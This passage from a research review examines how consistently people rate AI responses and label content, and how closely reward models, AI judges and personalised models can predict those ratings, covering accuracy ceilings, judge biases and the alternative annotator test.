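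Few other datasets can be used to check how often people give a response the same rating when they rate it again. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) notes that people rarely rate the same output twice in the datasets developers use most. It found some repeats in PRISM and examined cases where a person gave the same response clearly different scores. One participant gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

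In 57% of the inconsistent cases, the text gave people little basis for a stable preference, as when a chatbot replied "Hi there!" to "Hello". In another 32%, as with the Kanye question, people could reasonably judge the response in more than one way. Because the paper classifies only inconsistent cases, these percentages don't show how often people are inconsistent.

### Are people more consistent about content labels?

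Researchers also rarely measure how consistently people repeat their own content labels. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, tested this for hate speech labels over time and between English and German. They expected people to be less consistent when the language changed but did not find this. People agreed with their own earlier labels significantly less than researchers usually assume.

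A later study, *Consistency is Key* (2025), found that raters gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. This puts the accuracy ceiling for predicting a known rater between 75% and roughly 86%, and the number of possible answers hardly affects the upper end. The 75% consistency rate is close to the memory study's figure for strong preferences and seven points higher than its 68% for all preferences. But the memory study used pairs chosen for their differences and counted ties as mismatches, so the seven-point gap is weak evidence about which task is harder.

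Comparing ceilings between tasks makes sense only alongside the score a simple guess would get, because a high ceiling can still leave a simulator little room to improve on that guess. For the two imaginary raters who agreed on 92% of hate speech labels, the ceiling is between 92% and 96%. Always guessing "not hateful" would already score 92%, so a perfect simulator would add at most 4 points. For strong preferences in the memory study, a perfect simulator would beat the 55% baseline by 19 to 30 points.

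### Estimating ceilings from a few raters

When several people each label the same item once, their answers provide an estimate of the highest possible accuracy in predicting an unknown rater's label. The best prediction for each item is the most common label in the population, and the lowest possible error rate is 1 minus that label's share. This share is hard to estimate from only a few raters.

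Small panels make people look more predictable than they are. Suppose 60% of all raters would call a comment angry and 40% would call it sad. Three random raters will all agree 28% of the time and split two to one otherwise. The most common label among the three therefore has an average share of 76%, although the true ceiling on accuracy is 60%.

*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) examines how much having few raters affects the estimated ceiling for GoEmotions, which averages 3.41 raters per comment. With the emotions grouped into seven classes, the lowest possible error was 25.8% when calculated directly from the share of raters who chose each class, and 39.1% with a method designed to correct for small samples. The ceiling for predicting a random rater's label is therefore between about 61% and 74%.

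Raters' mistakes add to the uncertainty. When Inoshita also tried to remove the effect of careless labels, the uncorrected shares gave a lowest possible error of 19.7%, or a ceiling of about 80%. Whether this is the right ceiling depends on whether a simulator should predict what people actually say, including their mistakes, or what they would say if they were careful.

The choice of method also determines how good existing models look. Different estimates implied that 38% to 103% of one widely available emotion classifier's errors were unavoidable. A figure above 100% is impossible, since it would mean that the classifier beats a perfect simulator. Inoshita accepts only the conclusion that holds under the most cautious estimates, which is that at least about 33% of the classifier's errors are unavoidable. Inoshita used some of each comment's raters to estimate the ceiling and the others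 to test the model, so that the same labels weren't used for both.

*TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) gives two ceilings without such a correction. Panels of five professional designers compared pairs of AI-generated graphic designs. They were unanimous on 17.3% of pairs, split four to one on 36.1% and split three to two on 46.6%. For a model that predicts the panel's majority, the first ceiling calculated from these figures is 0.741, the average share of designers who sided with the majority. The second is 0.767, the accuracy of a simulator that gets every unanimous or four-to-one pair right and guesses on three-to-two splits.

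If five people voted by flipping coins, both measures would be 0.69, although nobody can predict coin flips with better than 50% accuracy. The figures are high partly because each person's vote counts toward the majority it is compared with.

The match rate between two designers avoids this problem. The splits imply that two random designers agreed on 57.6% of pairs, so the ceiling for predicting one unknown designer is between 58% and 69%. Each pair received five votes, and the share of pairs that split four to one suggests which end is more likely. That share would be about 26.5% if designers all agreed on some pairs and chose at random on the rest, which would put the ceiling at 58%. It would be 38.6% if every pair divided designers in the same proportion, which would put the ceiling at 69%. The actual share was 36.1%, which suggests a ceiling near the top of the range.

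A panel's majority is easier to predict than one designer's choice. If 69% of designers favoured the same side on every pair, most of a five-person panel would choose that side about 83% of the time. Zhu and colleagues' model matched the majority on 61.1% of pairs, so it may have more room to improve than either published ceiling suggests.

The table collects the ceilings from real data. Only rows with the same target are comparable.

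| What raters judged | Target | Possible ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| AI responses with or without memories, all preferences | Known rater | 68% to 80% |
| AI responses with or without memories, strong preferences | Known rater | 74% to 85% |
| Four language tasks | Known rater | 75% to 86% |
| AI-written stories | Unknown rater | 52% to 60% |
| AI-generated research ideas, ties allowed | Unknown rater | 44% to 60% |
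| AI-generated graphic designs | Unknown rater | 58% to 69% |
| Emotion, seven classes | Unknown rater | 61% to 74% |

For an unknown rater, the accuracy range for emotion lies just above the ranges for stories and research ideas and overlaps the one for graphic designs, even though a simulator has to choose among seven groups of emotions but only two or three verdicts on the AI output. However, stories, research ideas and graphic designs are more a matter of taste than many questions people ask a chatbot.

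### Why averages are easier to predict

Averaging many raters' answers cancels out much of their inconsistency. Let r be the reliability of a single rating, meaning the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the items. The rest comes from differences between raters and from noise. If those are independent from one rater to the next, averaging k ratings divides their variance by k:

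reliability of the average = r / (r + (1 − r)/k)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula. If a single rating has a reliability of 0.3, averages become reliable quickly:

| Raters averaged | Reliability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.68 |
| 20 | 0.90 |
| 75 | 0.97 |

Single ratings of AI responses can also be reliable. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people scored 300 responses, and the average correlation between two people's scores was 0.967. Averaging all nine people's scores raised the reliability only to 0.996. Agreement this high is unusual, but it shows that judging AI output doesn't by itself make raters inconsistent.

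In most studies, single answers are much noisier than averages. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked people whether an advertisement should appear before a chatbot's response, early in it, late in it or after it. Participants compared two positions at a time, and the researchers combined their choices into one preference score for each position. To test whether the scores were stable, the researchers repeatedly split the conversations into two random halves and correlated the scores from each half. After a correction for the smaller size of the halves, reliability was 0.975 when the advertisement had a "sponsored" label and 0.966 when it didn't.

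Each half contained about 774 judgments of overall preference, which the researchers reduced to four scores. The individual judgments were far harder to predict. People answered six questions about each pair, choosing the first version, the second or a tie. Across all six questions, the best of eight leading AI models gave the same answer as the person only 48% of the time with the label and 50% without it.

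Knowing the four scores perfectly would not help much in predicting a single answer. With the label, the position after the response had the highest score, 0.364, and the position before it had the lowest, 0.176. If we ignore ties and the order of presentation, these scores imply that people prefer the later position 67% of the time. A simulator that knew only the scores would be wrong about a third of the time even on this comparison, which is the easiest. It could improve by learning how preferences depend on the conversation or the rater, but the split-half reliability doesn't show how much, and Ai and colleagues warn that it is not a ceiling on performance.

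The same effect helps to explain why GPT-4o, in the PRISM-X experiment, predicted pooled rankings so much better than individual favourites.

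## How close do reward models and AI judges come to human agreement?

Reward models and AI judges now predict people's choices between AI responses about as well as one person's choices predict another's. In most recent tests on real human choices, they are right 60% to 75% of the time. A perfect simulator could be right more often than two people agree with each other. AI judges come closer to human agreement on questions with a checkable answer. In a test of whether models can replace human raters, models from 2024 passed more often on content labels than on response ratings.

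### The figures from 2022

Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers chose the same response only about 63% of the time, which Bai and colleagues considered poor compared with similar projects. They had not selected the crowdworkers for agreement and did not expect them to check many facts. On a sample of about 320 pairs, the largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, although it was trained only on the crowdworkers' choices.

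OpenAI reported higher agreement for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). It hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. The raters who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group that had not taken OpenAI's screening test agreed 77.3% of the time. OpenAI also divided its raters into five groups and trained each reward model on data from four of them. These models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by the raters in their training data and 69.6% of choices by the group left out.

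The reward models therefore did about as well as a second person would have. Given 72.6% agreement between raters, the formula from the previous section puts the highest possible accuracy for predicting an unknown rater between 73% and 84%. A reward model that always picked the more popular response could beat human agreement by up to 11 points without superhuman insight, because each person sometimes picks the less popular response and the model never would.

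People can get the same advantage by voting. In an earlier OpenAI project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), single raters matched a researcher's choice between two summaries 72% of the time, and the majority of three raters matched it 77%. Voting would not have helped if people all agreed on some pairs and guessed on the rest, and it would have raised the match rate to about 78% if every pair divided people in the same proportion. The actual gain suggests a ceiling near the top of the possible range of 72% to 83%, assuming that researchers and raters judge alike.

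Researchers in that project also agreed with each other less often when both summaries came from the same model (about 65% of the time) than when one was a human-written reference (about 80%). They agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed with each other. Discussion may have revealed mistakes that one of them had missed, or one may have given in to the other.

### Matching a majority is easier than matching a person

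*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) reviews earlier studies and finds that well-prompted AI judges are "at or above the inter-annotator agreement ceiling" in subjective domains. However, agreement between raters doesn't limit how well a judge can score, and many of these comparisons measure the judge against a majority vote but people against one another.

*STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) shows how much it matters whether an AI judge is compared with the majority or with one person. It collected judgments of argument quality from 288 people. The AI judge matched the majority 72.0% of the time, while two people matched each other only 56.0% of the time. At that level of agreement, the majority could be as large as 67% on every pair compared. If it were, the judge would match a randomly chosen person 0.72 × 0.67 + 0.28 × 0.33 = 57% of the time, and its lead would shrink from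 16 points to about one.

*Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) found the same pattern but cautioned against overinterpreting it, because a majority vote removes much of the noise in individual ratings.

### Recent results on real choices

The largest recent test uses votes from Arena, a site where people give the same request to two unnamed models and choose the better result. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) analysed 6,858 votes between pairs of AI-built websites, leaving out ties. The voters had spent one to ten minutes using the sites. Gemini 3 Flash, used as an AI judge, predicted 65.6% of the votes when it saw only the code. Adding a screenshot raised this to 67.6%, and adding a record of an AI agent clicking through each site raised it to 69.1%.

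Missing information therefore explains only a small part of the judge's errors. Neither the screenshots nor the recordings reliably helped a second judge, GPT-5.6 Luna. A reward model that Chi and colleagues trained on 20,160 earlier votes predicted 68.2% of the new votes from code and 70.2% with the recordings. Calculating a ceiling for these votes would require a second vote on the same pairs.

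*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve judges on 2,205 pairs of chatbot responses in seven languages. A trained rater compared each pair on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, choosing a response or declaring a tie each time. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched the rater 68.8% of the time on average, compared with 66.0% for always giving the most common verdict.

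That small lead understates the judge's ability. Raters declared ties in 94.6% of safety comparisons and 72.4% of truthfulness comparisons, so a constant guess does very well on those questions. Macro-F1 avoids this problem by averaging the F1 scores for each verdict, so rare verdicts count as much as common ones. Gemini scored 49.4 out of 100 on this measure, and the constant guess scored 28.3. Some judges still did badly. GPT-4o mini, for example, matched the raters 46.6% of the time, while always declaring a tie would have matched them 47.7% of the time.

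Gemini's macro-F1 was higher on relevance (58.5) and truthfulness (53.2) than on naturalness (40.2), which is more a matter of taste. The judges include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 but no newer models, so current ones might do better. The benchmark has only one set of verdicts per pair, so we can't tell how often a second rater would have agreed.

Results vary widely between reward models and between subjects. *DualEval* (2026) tested a proprietary reward model and a public one on chatbot comparisons in which people had picked a winner.

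| Subject | Pairs | Proprietary reward model | Public reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| General | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% |
| Miscellaneous | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% |

Both models did best on mathematics, probably because one answer in a pair is often simply wrong. Across all 891 pairs, the proprietary model was right about 75% of the time and the public one about 62%.

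Smaller tests give similar figures. In *Towards Spec Learning* (2026), GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 each matched 75% of human choices in Anthropic's helpfulness data and 65% in data from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. With only 40 pairs from each source, each figure could be off by about 15 points.

Judgments that need expertise are not necessarily easier to predict. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) trained reward models to predict which of two hypotheses scientists would rate higher. Accuracy levelled off near 60%, and a model with 32 billion parameters did no better than one with 14 billion. The plateau could be due to inconsistency in the scientists' ratings, too little training data, or the models' lack of relevant knowledge.

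### Benchmarks with a built-in right answer

Much higher scores usually come from benchmarks whose creators decided in advance which response is better. They may pair a correct solution with a buggy one, or a strong model's answer with a weak model's. These benchmarks test whether a reward model can recognise a known difference in quality, and the score depends heavily on how obvious the difference is. *RightDiff* (2026) reports that the reward model InternLM2-7B-Reward scored 99.2% on the chat questions in RewardBench, a popular benchmark, but 61.7% on those in RM-Bench, which varies the style of the responses to mislead reward models. On RM-Bench's coding questions it scored 49.7%, no better than guessing.

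People can also agree about which response has a deliberately added flaw and still disagree about which response they like. *IsoVRBench* (2026) tests reward models for AI-generated video by degrading videos in known ways, such as using a weaker generator. People identified the better video in 84% to 100% of pairs, depending on the flaw. When they compared videos from three finished generators and chose the one they preferred, two sets of choices matched only 59.4% of the time (kappa 0.18). The rankings of the three generators were fairly consistent within each set but differed between the two sets. A reward model could therefore detect every added flaw and still predict people's preferences poorly.

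On a benchmark like this, a model can score higher by departing from human judgment. Bai and colleagues' reward model scored 86% on comparisons that researchers had written to test helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. People averaged 75%, so a model that exactly reproduced their judgments would also have scored 75%. The reward model's worst error was rating a detailed but misleading account of US elections above an honest "I don't know".

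AI judges often agree with people when the task is to apply a specific standard. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), a judge given a reference answer agreed with people 92.67% of the time on whether an answer was correct. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), the judge agreed with people 86.7% of the time (a kappa of 0.71) on whether a chatbot's response broke a particular rule, while people agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (a kappa of 0.76).

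These judgments are about AI responses, but they resemble content labels because the rater decides whether a text has a stated property. The results suggest that predictability depends more on what raters are asked than on whether an AI wrote the text.

### When judges agree with each other

In the research-ideas study described earlier, *Distill, Debate, Discover*, two researchers in language processing ranked four AI-written proposals on each of ten topics, using five criteria: novelty, significance, feasibility, clarity and expected effectiveness. On each topic, one proposal came from the study's own system, InsightAgents, and the others from three older systems. Comparing InsightAgents with each older system on every topic and criterion gives 150 comparisons. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 made the same comparisons, and the paper reports how often the verdicts matched.

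| Pair of raters | Same verdict | Tie from only one | Opposite preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol and a person | 63.7% | 26.3% | 10.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and a person | 65.0% | 27.7% | 7.3% |
| Two people | 44.0% | 46.0% | 10.0% |
| Two AI judges | 82.0% | 11.3% | 6.7% |

The judges matched each other much more often than they matched either researcher. Most of that gap comes from ties, so it is weak evidence that the judges share tastes that people lack. One researcher declared ties in 30% to 83% of comparisons, depending on the criterion, while the other researcher and both judges did so in at most 17%. If we leave out cases where only one member of a pair declared a tie, the judges matched each other 92% of the time and matched people 86% and 90% of the time, while two people matched each other 81% of the time.

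Opposite preferences were also rare partly because InsightAgents usually won. On novelty, the people and the judges each preferred an older system in at most 7% of comparisons. Even if each rater had chosen at random in those proportions, any two would have had opposite preferences at most 13% of the time.

Judges may also agree often because both are good at predicting the most popular verdict. If both predicted it perfectly, they would always match each other but would often differ from individual people. Two judges siding together against a clear human majority would be better evidence of shared tastes, but two researchers are too few to establish such a majority. The judges also sometimes disagreed sharply. Across 100 topics, with ties counted as half a win, InsightAgents beat its closest rival on clarity 77% of the time according to GPT-5.6 Sol but 34% according to Claude Opus 4.8.

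Other studies also suggest that AI judges share tastes. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found that judges' scores in one dataset correlated more with each other than with people's scores, by 0.11 to 0.15 depending on the criterion. Mikhailov and colleagues found that combining judges did not help. A vote of the five best reached 68.2% accuracy, slightly below the best judge alone, and a vote of all twelve reached 63.7%. If the five had made independent errors and there were only two possible verdicts, their vote would have been right about 74% of the time.

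Some overlap in AI judges' errors is unavoidable, because every good judge will be wrong when a person gives an unusual rating. The overlap would be larger if the judges also favored the same kinds of responses. A second judge's agreement is therefore weak evidence that the first judge's verdict matches what people think.

### Judges change their verdicts

AI judges can give different verdicts when they repeat a comparison. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran each judge three times on two tasks, and the table shows how closely the three runs agreed, measured by alpha. The judges had to decide whether a summary contained a factual error and compare two chatbot conversations from MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions.

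| Judge | Factual errors in summaries | Chatbot comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 | 0.79 | 0.56 |

All three judges were more consistent about factual errors, which are closer to a content label. This pattern does not always hold, since judges that scored summaries on a scale were fairly consistent about coherence but very inconsistent about fluency.

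The variation comes from sampling, the random element in how a model chooses its words. Developers can turn sampling off to get the same verdict every time, but this lowered accuracy on factual errors by 0.2 to 0.7 points. A repeatable verdict can still be wrong. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with people's.

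On MT-Bench, the gap between Qwen3 and people also depends on the measure. Qwen3 matched the human verdict 71.9% of the time and people matched it 82.7% of the time, a gap of 11 points. The gap is much smaller when measured by alpha, which was 0.43 between Qwen3 and people and 0.48 between people. The 82.7% appears to compare people with a majority that includes their own votes, which would inflate the figure.

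Reversing the order of two responses can also change an AI judge's verdict. In the research-ideas study, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same verdict in both orders at least 89% of the time on novelty, feasibility and effectiveness. Claude Opus 4.8 did so at least 80% of the time on those criteria, but only 72% to 76% of the time on significance and clarity. Mikhailov and colleagues found that judges tend to favour the response shown first. Researchers can reduce the problem by running each comparison in both orders, as Chi and colleagues did.

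Asking AI judges to explain their verdicts is a less reliable way to improve their agreement with people. When Mikhailov and colleagues had judges write a reason before each verdict, agreement did not consistently improve. The judges could write reasons supporting their verdicts even when people had chosen differently, so a coherent explanation is little evidence that a verdict is right.

### Length and familiar style

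People often prefer longer responses, so a judge is biased towards length only if it favours longer responses more than people do. In the PRIMEAPE study, ten of the twelve judges chose the longer response more often than the human raters did.

Such a preference can affect the models that developers train. Chi and colleagues trained two website-building models, one with a reward model that scored only code and the other with a reward model that scored only recordings of the finished sites. The second website-building model wrote 35.7% less code and produced sites of comparable quality. The code-based reward model had apparently rewarded code that didn't benefit the user.

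AI judges also tend to favour text that resembles their own. Mikhailov and colleagues checked twelve pairs of a judge and a response-writing model from the same family. In nine, the judge favoured its own family, most clearly on overall quality and naturalness. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, summarising other research, notes that the cause may be a preference for familiar text. If so, a judge could also favour an unrelated model with a similar style, and choosing a judge from a different company would not fully solve the problem.

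Training on human choices seems to bring a model's priorities closer to people's. Buyl and colleagues compared how people and models rank principles, such as respecting privacy, when two of them conflict. Reward models trained on people's choices could closely match the human ranking, while general models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed from it substantially.

### The alternative annotator test

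A judge can disagree with people fairly often and still be as useful as another human rater. Calderon and colleagues designed a test for this, which they call the alternative annotator test. It needs at least three people who have rated the same 50 to 100 items, and it works as follows:

1. Set aside one rater, such as Dan.
2. For each item, count how many of the remaining raters the model matches and how many Dan matches. Whichever matches more wins the item, and both win if they match equally many.
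3. Calculate the share of items the model wins (ρ_model) and the share Dan wins (ρ_Dan).
4. Test whether ρ_model is significantly greater than ρ_Dan − ε, where ε is an allowance for the model being cheaper.
5. Repeat with each of the other raters, correcting for the number of tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of the raters.

In the earlier example, Ada, Ben and Cleo called a post hateful and Dan and Eve did not. Suppose a model also calls it hateful. With Dan set aside, the model matches three of the remaining four people and Dan matches only Eve, so the model wins. With Ada set aside, the model and Ada each match two, so both win.

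Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts, who cost more. The choice of ε can change the result. Suppose the model wins 80 of 100 items and Dan wins 85, including 65 that both win. The difference of 0.05 is significantly smaller than 0.2 but not than 0.1, so the model could replace Dan if he were an expert but not if he were a crowdworker.

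They tested six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, without giving them any examples. The table covers the text tasks that clearly ask for a content label or a response rating. The last column gives the highest average ρ_model across raters.

| Task | Kind | Models that passed | Highest average ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star rating of a restaurant review | Content label | 6 of 6 | 0.90 |
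| Sentiment of a restaurant review | Content label | 5 of 6 | 0.94 |
| Framing of climate articles | Content label | 5 of 6 | 0.92 |
| Relation between two words | Content label | 2 of 6 | 0.74 |
| Emotional support in chatbot answers | Response rating | 2 of 6 | 0.77 |
| Comparison of chatbot conversations (MT-Bench) | Response rating | 0 of 6 | 0.77 |
| Quality of AI-written summaries | Response rating | 0 of 6 | 0.62 |

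The models did better on content labels, except on word relations, where two people agreed only 33% of the time. Most models failed on each of the response ratings, even though they got the largest allowance there because the raters were experts. This is some of the most direct evidence that response ratings are harder to simulate, but human disagreement explains part of the difference. Two people agreed 86% of the time on sentiment but 66% on the chatbot comparisons, and Calderon and colleagues note that models are less likely to pass when raters are inconsistent.

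The summary scores appear to have failed mainly because the models used the scale differently from people. GPT-4o's scores correlated at 0.54 with the human scores but had an average ρ of only 0.48, while Mistral 7B had a correlation of 0.12 and the highest ρ, 0.62. When the researchers added four rated examples to the prompt and repeated the test on smaller samples, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o mini passed, probably because the examples showed them how people distribute their scores. A model can easily learn this kind of difference in severity. Examples did not help any model pass on the chatbot comparisons, where severity cancels out.

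The chatbot comparisons also came from a small set, about 82 pairs per rater, but that alone probably doesn't explain the failures. If the model and the rater each won outright about as often as in the example with Dan, a model exactly as good as a rater would still beat that rater roughly nine times out of ten.

An average ρ is easy to overrate because ties count as full wins for the judge. If a judge and all the human raters chose between two answers at random, the judge would match the rater set aside half of the time and win those items automatically. It would also win at least half of the rest, for an average ρ of 0.75 or more. The judge of argument quality in *STATe-of-Thoughts* scored 0.841, which is less impressive than it sounds because two people agreed only 56% of the time on that task.

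The test also rewards predicting the majority. Calderon and colleagues prove that a model that always gives the majority answer gets a perfect ρ of 1. They suggest a modified version of the test for subjective tasks where minority opinions matter.

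## Can a model predict what one particular person will say?

A model given some of a person's earlier choices between AI responses can predict that person's next choices slightly better than a model without them. Giving a model only the person's age, gender or education helps very little, for both response ratings and content labels. For content labels, predictions improve clearly when the model is given the rater's identity, even when the text is a chatbot conversation. The gains look smaller for response ratings, but most studies of those ratings gave their models far fewer examples of each person's judgments, so it is unclear whether individuals are harder to predict when they rate AI responses.

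### Demographics and content labels

Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, measured how much of the variation in content labels a rater's characteristics can explain. They fitted this model to ten datasets:

label = average for this text + effects of the rater's characteristics + remainder

The characteristics always included basic demographics, such as age and gender. Some datasets also recorded attitudes or habits, such as which media a person follows. The table gives the share of variation that each part explains in five of the datasets, with votes in the 2012 US presidential election for comparison.

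| Judgment | Rater's characteristics | Text | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of social media comments | 10.6% | 24.3% | 65.1% |
| Irony | 9.1% | 19.8% | 71.1% |
| Sentiment of tweets | 3.6% | 29.3% | 67.1% |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | 2.9% | 29.0% | 68.1% |
| Politeness of emails | 1.4% | 44.0% | 54.6% |
| Presidential vote | 71.9% | Not applicable | 28.1% |

The toxicity figure is the highest of the ten, and the lowest is 0.5%. Knowing a person's background and attitudes is usually enough to guess their vote, but it helps little in predicting whether they will find an email polite.

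The remainder combines noise, personal differences that the characteristics don't capture, and any effect of a characteristic that depends on the text. It includes these text-dependent effects because, in the model, a characteristic such as being older shifts every label by the same amount. The model would miss, for example, that one group is stricter than others about slurs but more lenient about insults. Hu and Collier therefore call the model a weak baseline.

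They then asked six language models from 2023 or earlier to predict individual labels, with and without a description of the rater. On average, predictions made with the description explained 3 percentage points more of the variation in one dataset and 1 point more in another, but 1 and 2 points less in the other two. GPT-4 did worse with the description in three of the four datasets.

The largest improvement probably had little to do with the raters. On one set of toxicity labels, adding the description of the rater to the prompt raised the share of the variation that Llama 2 explained from 17% to 40%, although the raters' characteristics accounted for only about 3%. The longer prompt may have made the task clearer or helped the model use the scale properly.

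Language models can use a description of a person when that person's characteristics affect their answers. Hu and Collier also tested questions that varied in how much these characteristics mattered. The more they mattered, the better the models predicted individual answers, and the best model explained up to 81% of the variation.

### Demographics as a name tag

Training a model on the labels could teach it connections between demographics and judgments that it didn't already know. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested this on five kinds of content label. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to predict the label a particular rater gave a particular text. Some versions received only the text. Others also received the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an arbitrary ID number such as "72", or both.

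When the test used new texts but familiar raters, demographics improved predictions over the text alone on all five tasks, and the ID number improved them much more. Adding demographics to the ID made no substantial difference. When the raters were new, neither demographics nor IDs gave more than a negligible improvement on any task. An ID number can't help predict a new rater's answers, but demographics should have helped if the model had learned how, say, older people rate offensive comments.

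The researchers suspected that the model used demographics to recognise individuals. A small pool of raters may include only one Asian woman in her late thirties with a graduate degree, so those details identify her. The researchers compared raters who had a unique combination of characteristics with raters who shared a common one. The gains were largest for raters with unique combinations, and there was no consistent gain for those with common ones.

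The five tasks did differ in how models responded to demographics without any training:

| Task | Raters | Training labels per rater | Prompted 8B model | Prompted 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intimacy of tweets | 261 | 34 | No gain or slightly worse | Slightly better |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | 262 | 35 | No gain or slightly worse | Worse |
| Politeness of emails | 506 | 35 | Better by about 3 points | Slightly better |
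| Safety of chatbot conversations | 123 | 244 | No gain or slightly worse | Worse |
| Sentiment of tweets | 1,481 | 29 | No gain or slightly worse | Slightly better |

The safety task is the most similar of the five to rating AI responses. Raters read 350 conversations between a person and a chatbot and marked each as safe, unsafe or unsure. They judged what an AI system wrote, but for a stated property, as with other content labels. The ID number helped here too, so people seem to have learnable habits when they judge the safety of AI output.

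The ID also helped the model predict the distribution of labels on texts that raters disagreed about. On every task except offensiveness, the distributions it predicted with the ID were nearly as accurate for these texts as for the others.

Other findings are less consistent. Orlikowski and colleagues cite an earlier study in which demographics improved predictions of individual ratings, but IDs made them worse than predictions from the text alone. They suggest that the dataset or the model's design could explain the difference.

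### Demographics and response ratings

PRISM's participant profiles allow a similar test for response ratings. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) had three sizes of Llama predict which of two answers a participant had rated higher.

| Model | Without demographics | With demographics |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 51.7% | 55.0% |
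| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 52.8% | 54.1% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 54.4% | 53.9% |

Random guessing would score 50%, and each figure has a margin of error of about 1.2 points. Only the smallest model clearly improved when the prompt included demographics. The researchers took that prompt from another paper, so some of the improvement may come from the prompt's wording. The largest model, which should be best at using information about a person, did not improve.

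Demographic groups do differ in how they rate AI responses. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) examined Community Alignment, a dataset in which people from several countries choose among four answers from one language model. Preferences for prose over lists varied with age, gender and education, and reactions to answers that stress environmental sustainability varied with country and politics. These differences are statistically reliable, but with a large dataset researchers can detect group differences that are far too small to predict what one person will choose.

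For both kinds of judgment, then, demographics are a poor guide to individuals.

### Learning from a rater's choices and reasons

A person's earlier judgments should be more informative. *PersonaJudge* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a language model can imitate a rater after seeing a few of that rater's judgments. Thirty-two professional raters compared pairs of responses from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data. For each of the two tasks, 21 people judged 100 pairs each, and ten people did both tasks. Three people judged each pair, which gave 4,200 judgments of 1,400 pairs across both tasks.

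Raters chose response A, response B or neutral while the interface recorded their clicks, mouse movements and scrolling. Afterwards they watched a replay of their session and explained aloud how they had understood the conversation, what they thought of each response and why they had made their choice. A judgment took just under a minute, and the explanation took about five minutes more.

The researchers set aside 60 of each rater's judgments for testing and drew examples from the other 40. PersonaJudge predicts a new judgment in two steps:

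1. The model sees examples of the rater's judgments, marked only as "has a preference" or "no preference". It predicts whether the rater will have a preference about the new pair. If not, the prediction is neutral.
2. If the model predicts a preference, it sees examples in which the rater preferred A or B and predicts which response the rater will prefer.

He and colleagues tried four language models, four numbers of examples (one, two, four and eight) and four kinds of information in the examples, making 64 set-ups. They compared the results with those of a plain judge, which used the same two steps but saw no examples. Averaged over all set-ups, accuracy rose from 0.452 to 0.480 on harmlessness and from 0.496 to 0.510 on helpfulness.

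The kind of information mattered more than the choice of model:

| What the examples contained | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No examples (plain judge) | 0.452 | 0.496 |
| Choices | 0.489 | 0.501 |
| Choices and interface logs | 0.457 | 0.492 |
| Choices, interface logs and spoken reasons | 0.469 | 0.510 |
| Choices and spoken reasons | 0.505 | 0.537 |

Spoken reasons improved predictions, probably because they state what the rater cares about, which the model would otherwise have to infer from the choice alone. The logs, which were long lists of raw events, made predictions worse. A summary, such as how long the rater spent on each response, might have been more useful.

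Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples and spoken reasons was the best single set-up across both tasks. It scored 0.581 on harmlessness, 9.9 points above the same model without examples, and 0.558 on helpfulness, a gain of 5.8 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored slightly higher on helpfulness alone. The best of 64 set-ups will score well partly by luck. After a correction for the number of comparisons, only three set-ups beat the plain judge significantly on harmlessness, and none did on helpfulness.

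All four language models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may learn more from the same examples.

### How much of the gain is personal?

Examples can help a model without teaching it anything about the particular rater, since they may, for example, show how raters in general use the scale. To separate the two effects, He and colleagues checked how often the target rater's answer matched predictions made for other people who had judged the same pair, based on those people's examples. These predictions matched 45.0% of the time on harmlessness and 47.1% on helpfulness, compared with 47.7% and 51.5% for predictions based on the rater's own examples.

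Using the right person's history therefore improved the model's predictions by about 3 points on harmlessness and 4 on helpfulness. This is the study's best evidence that the model learned something specific to each person.

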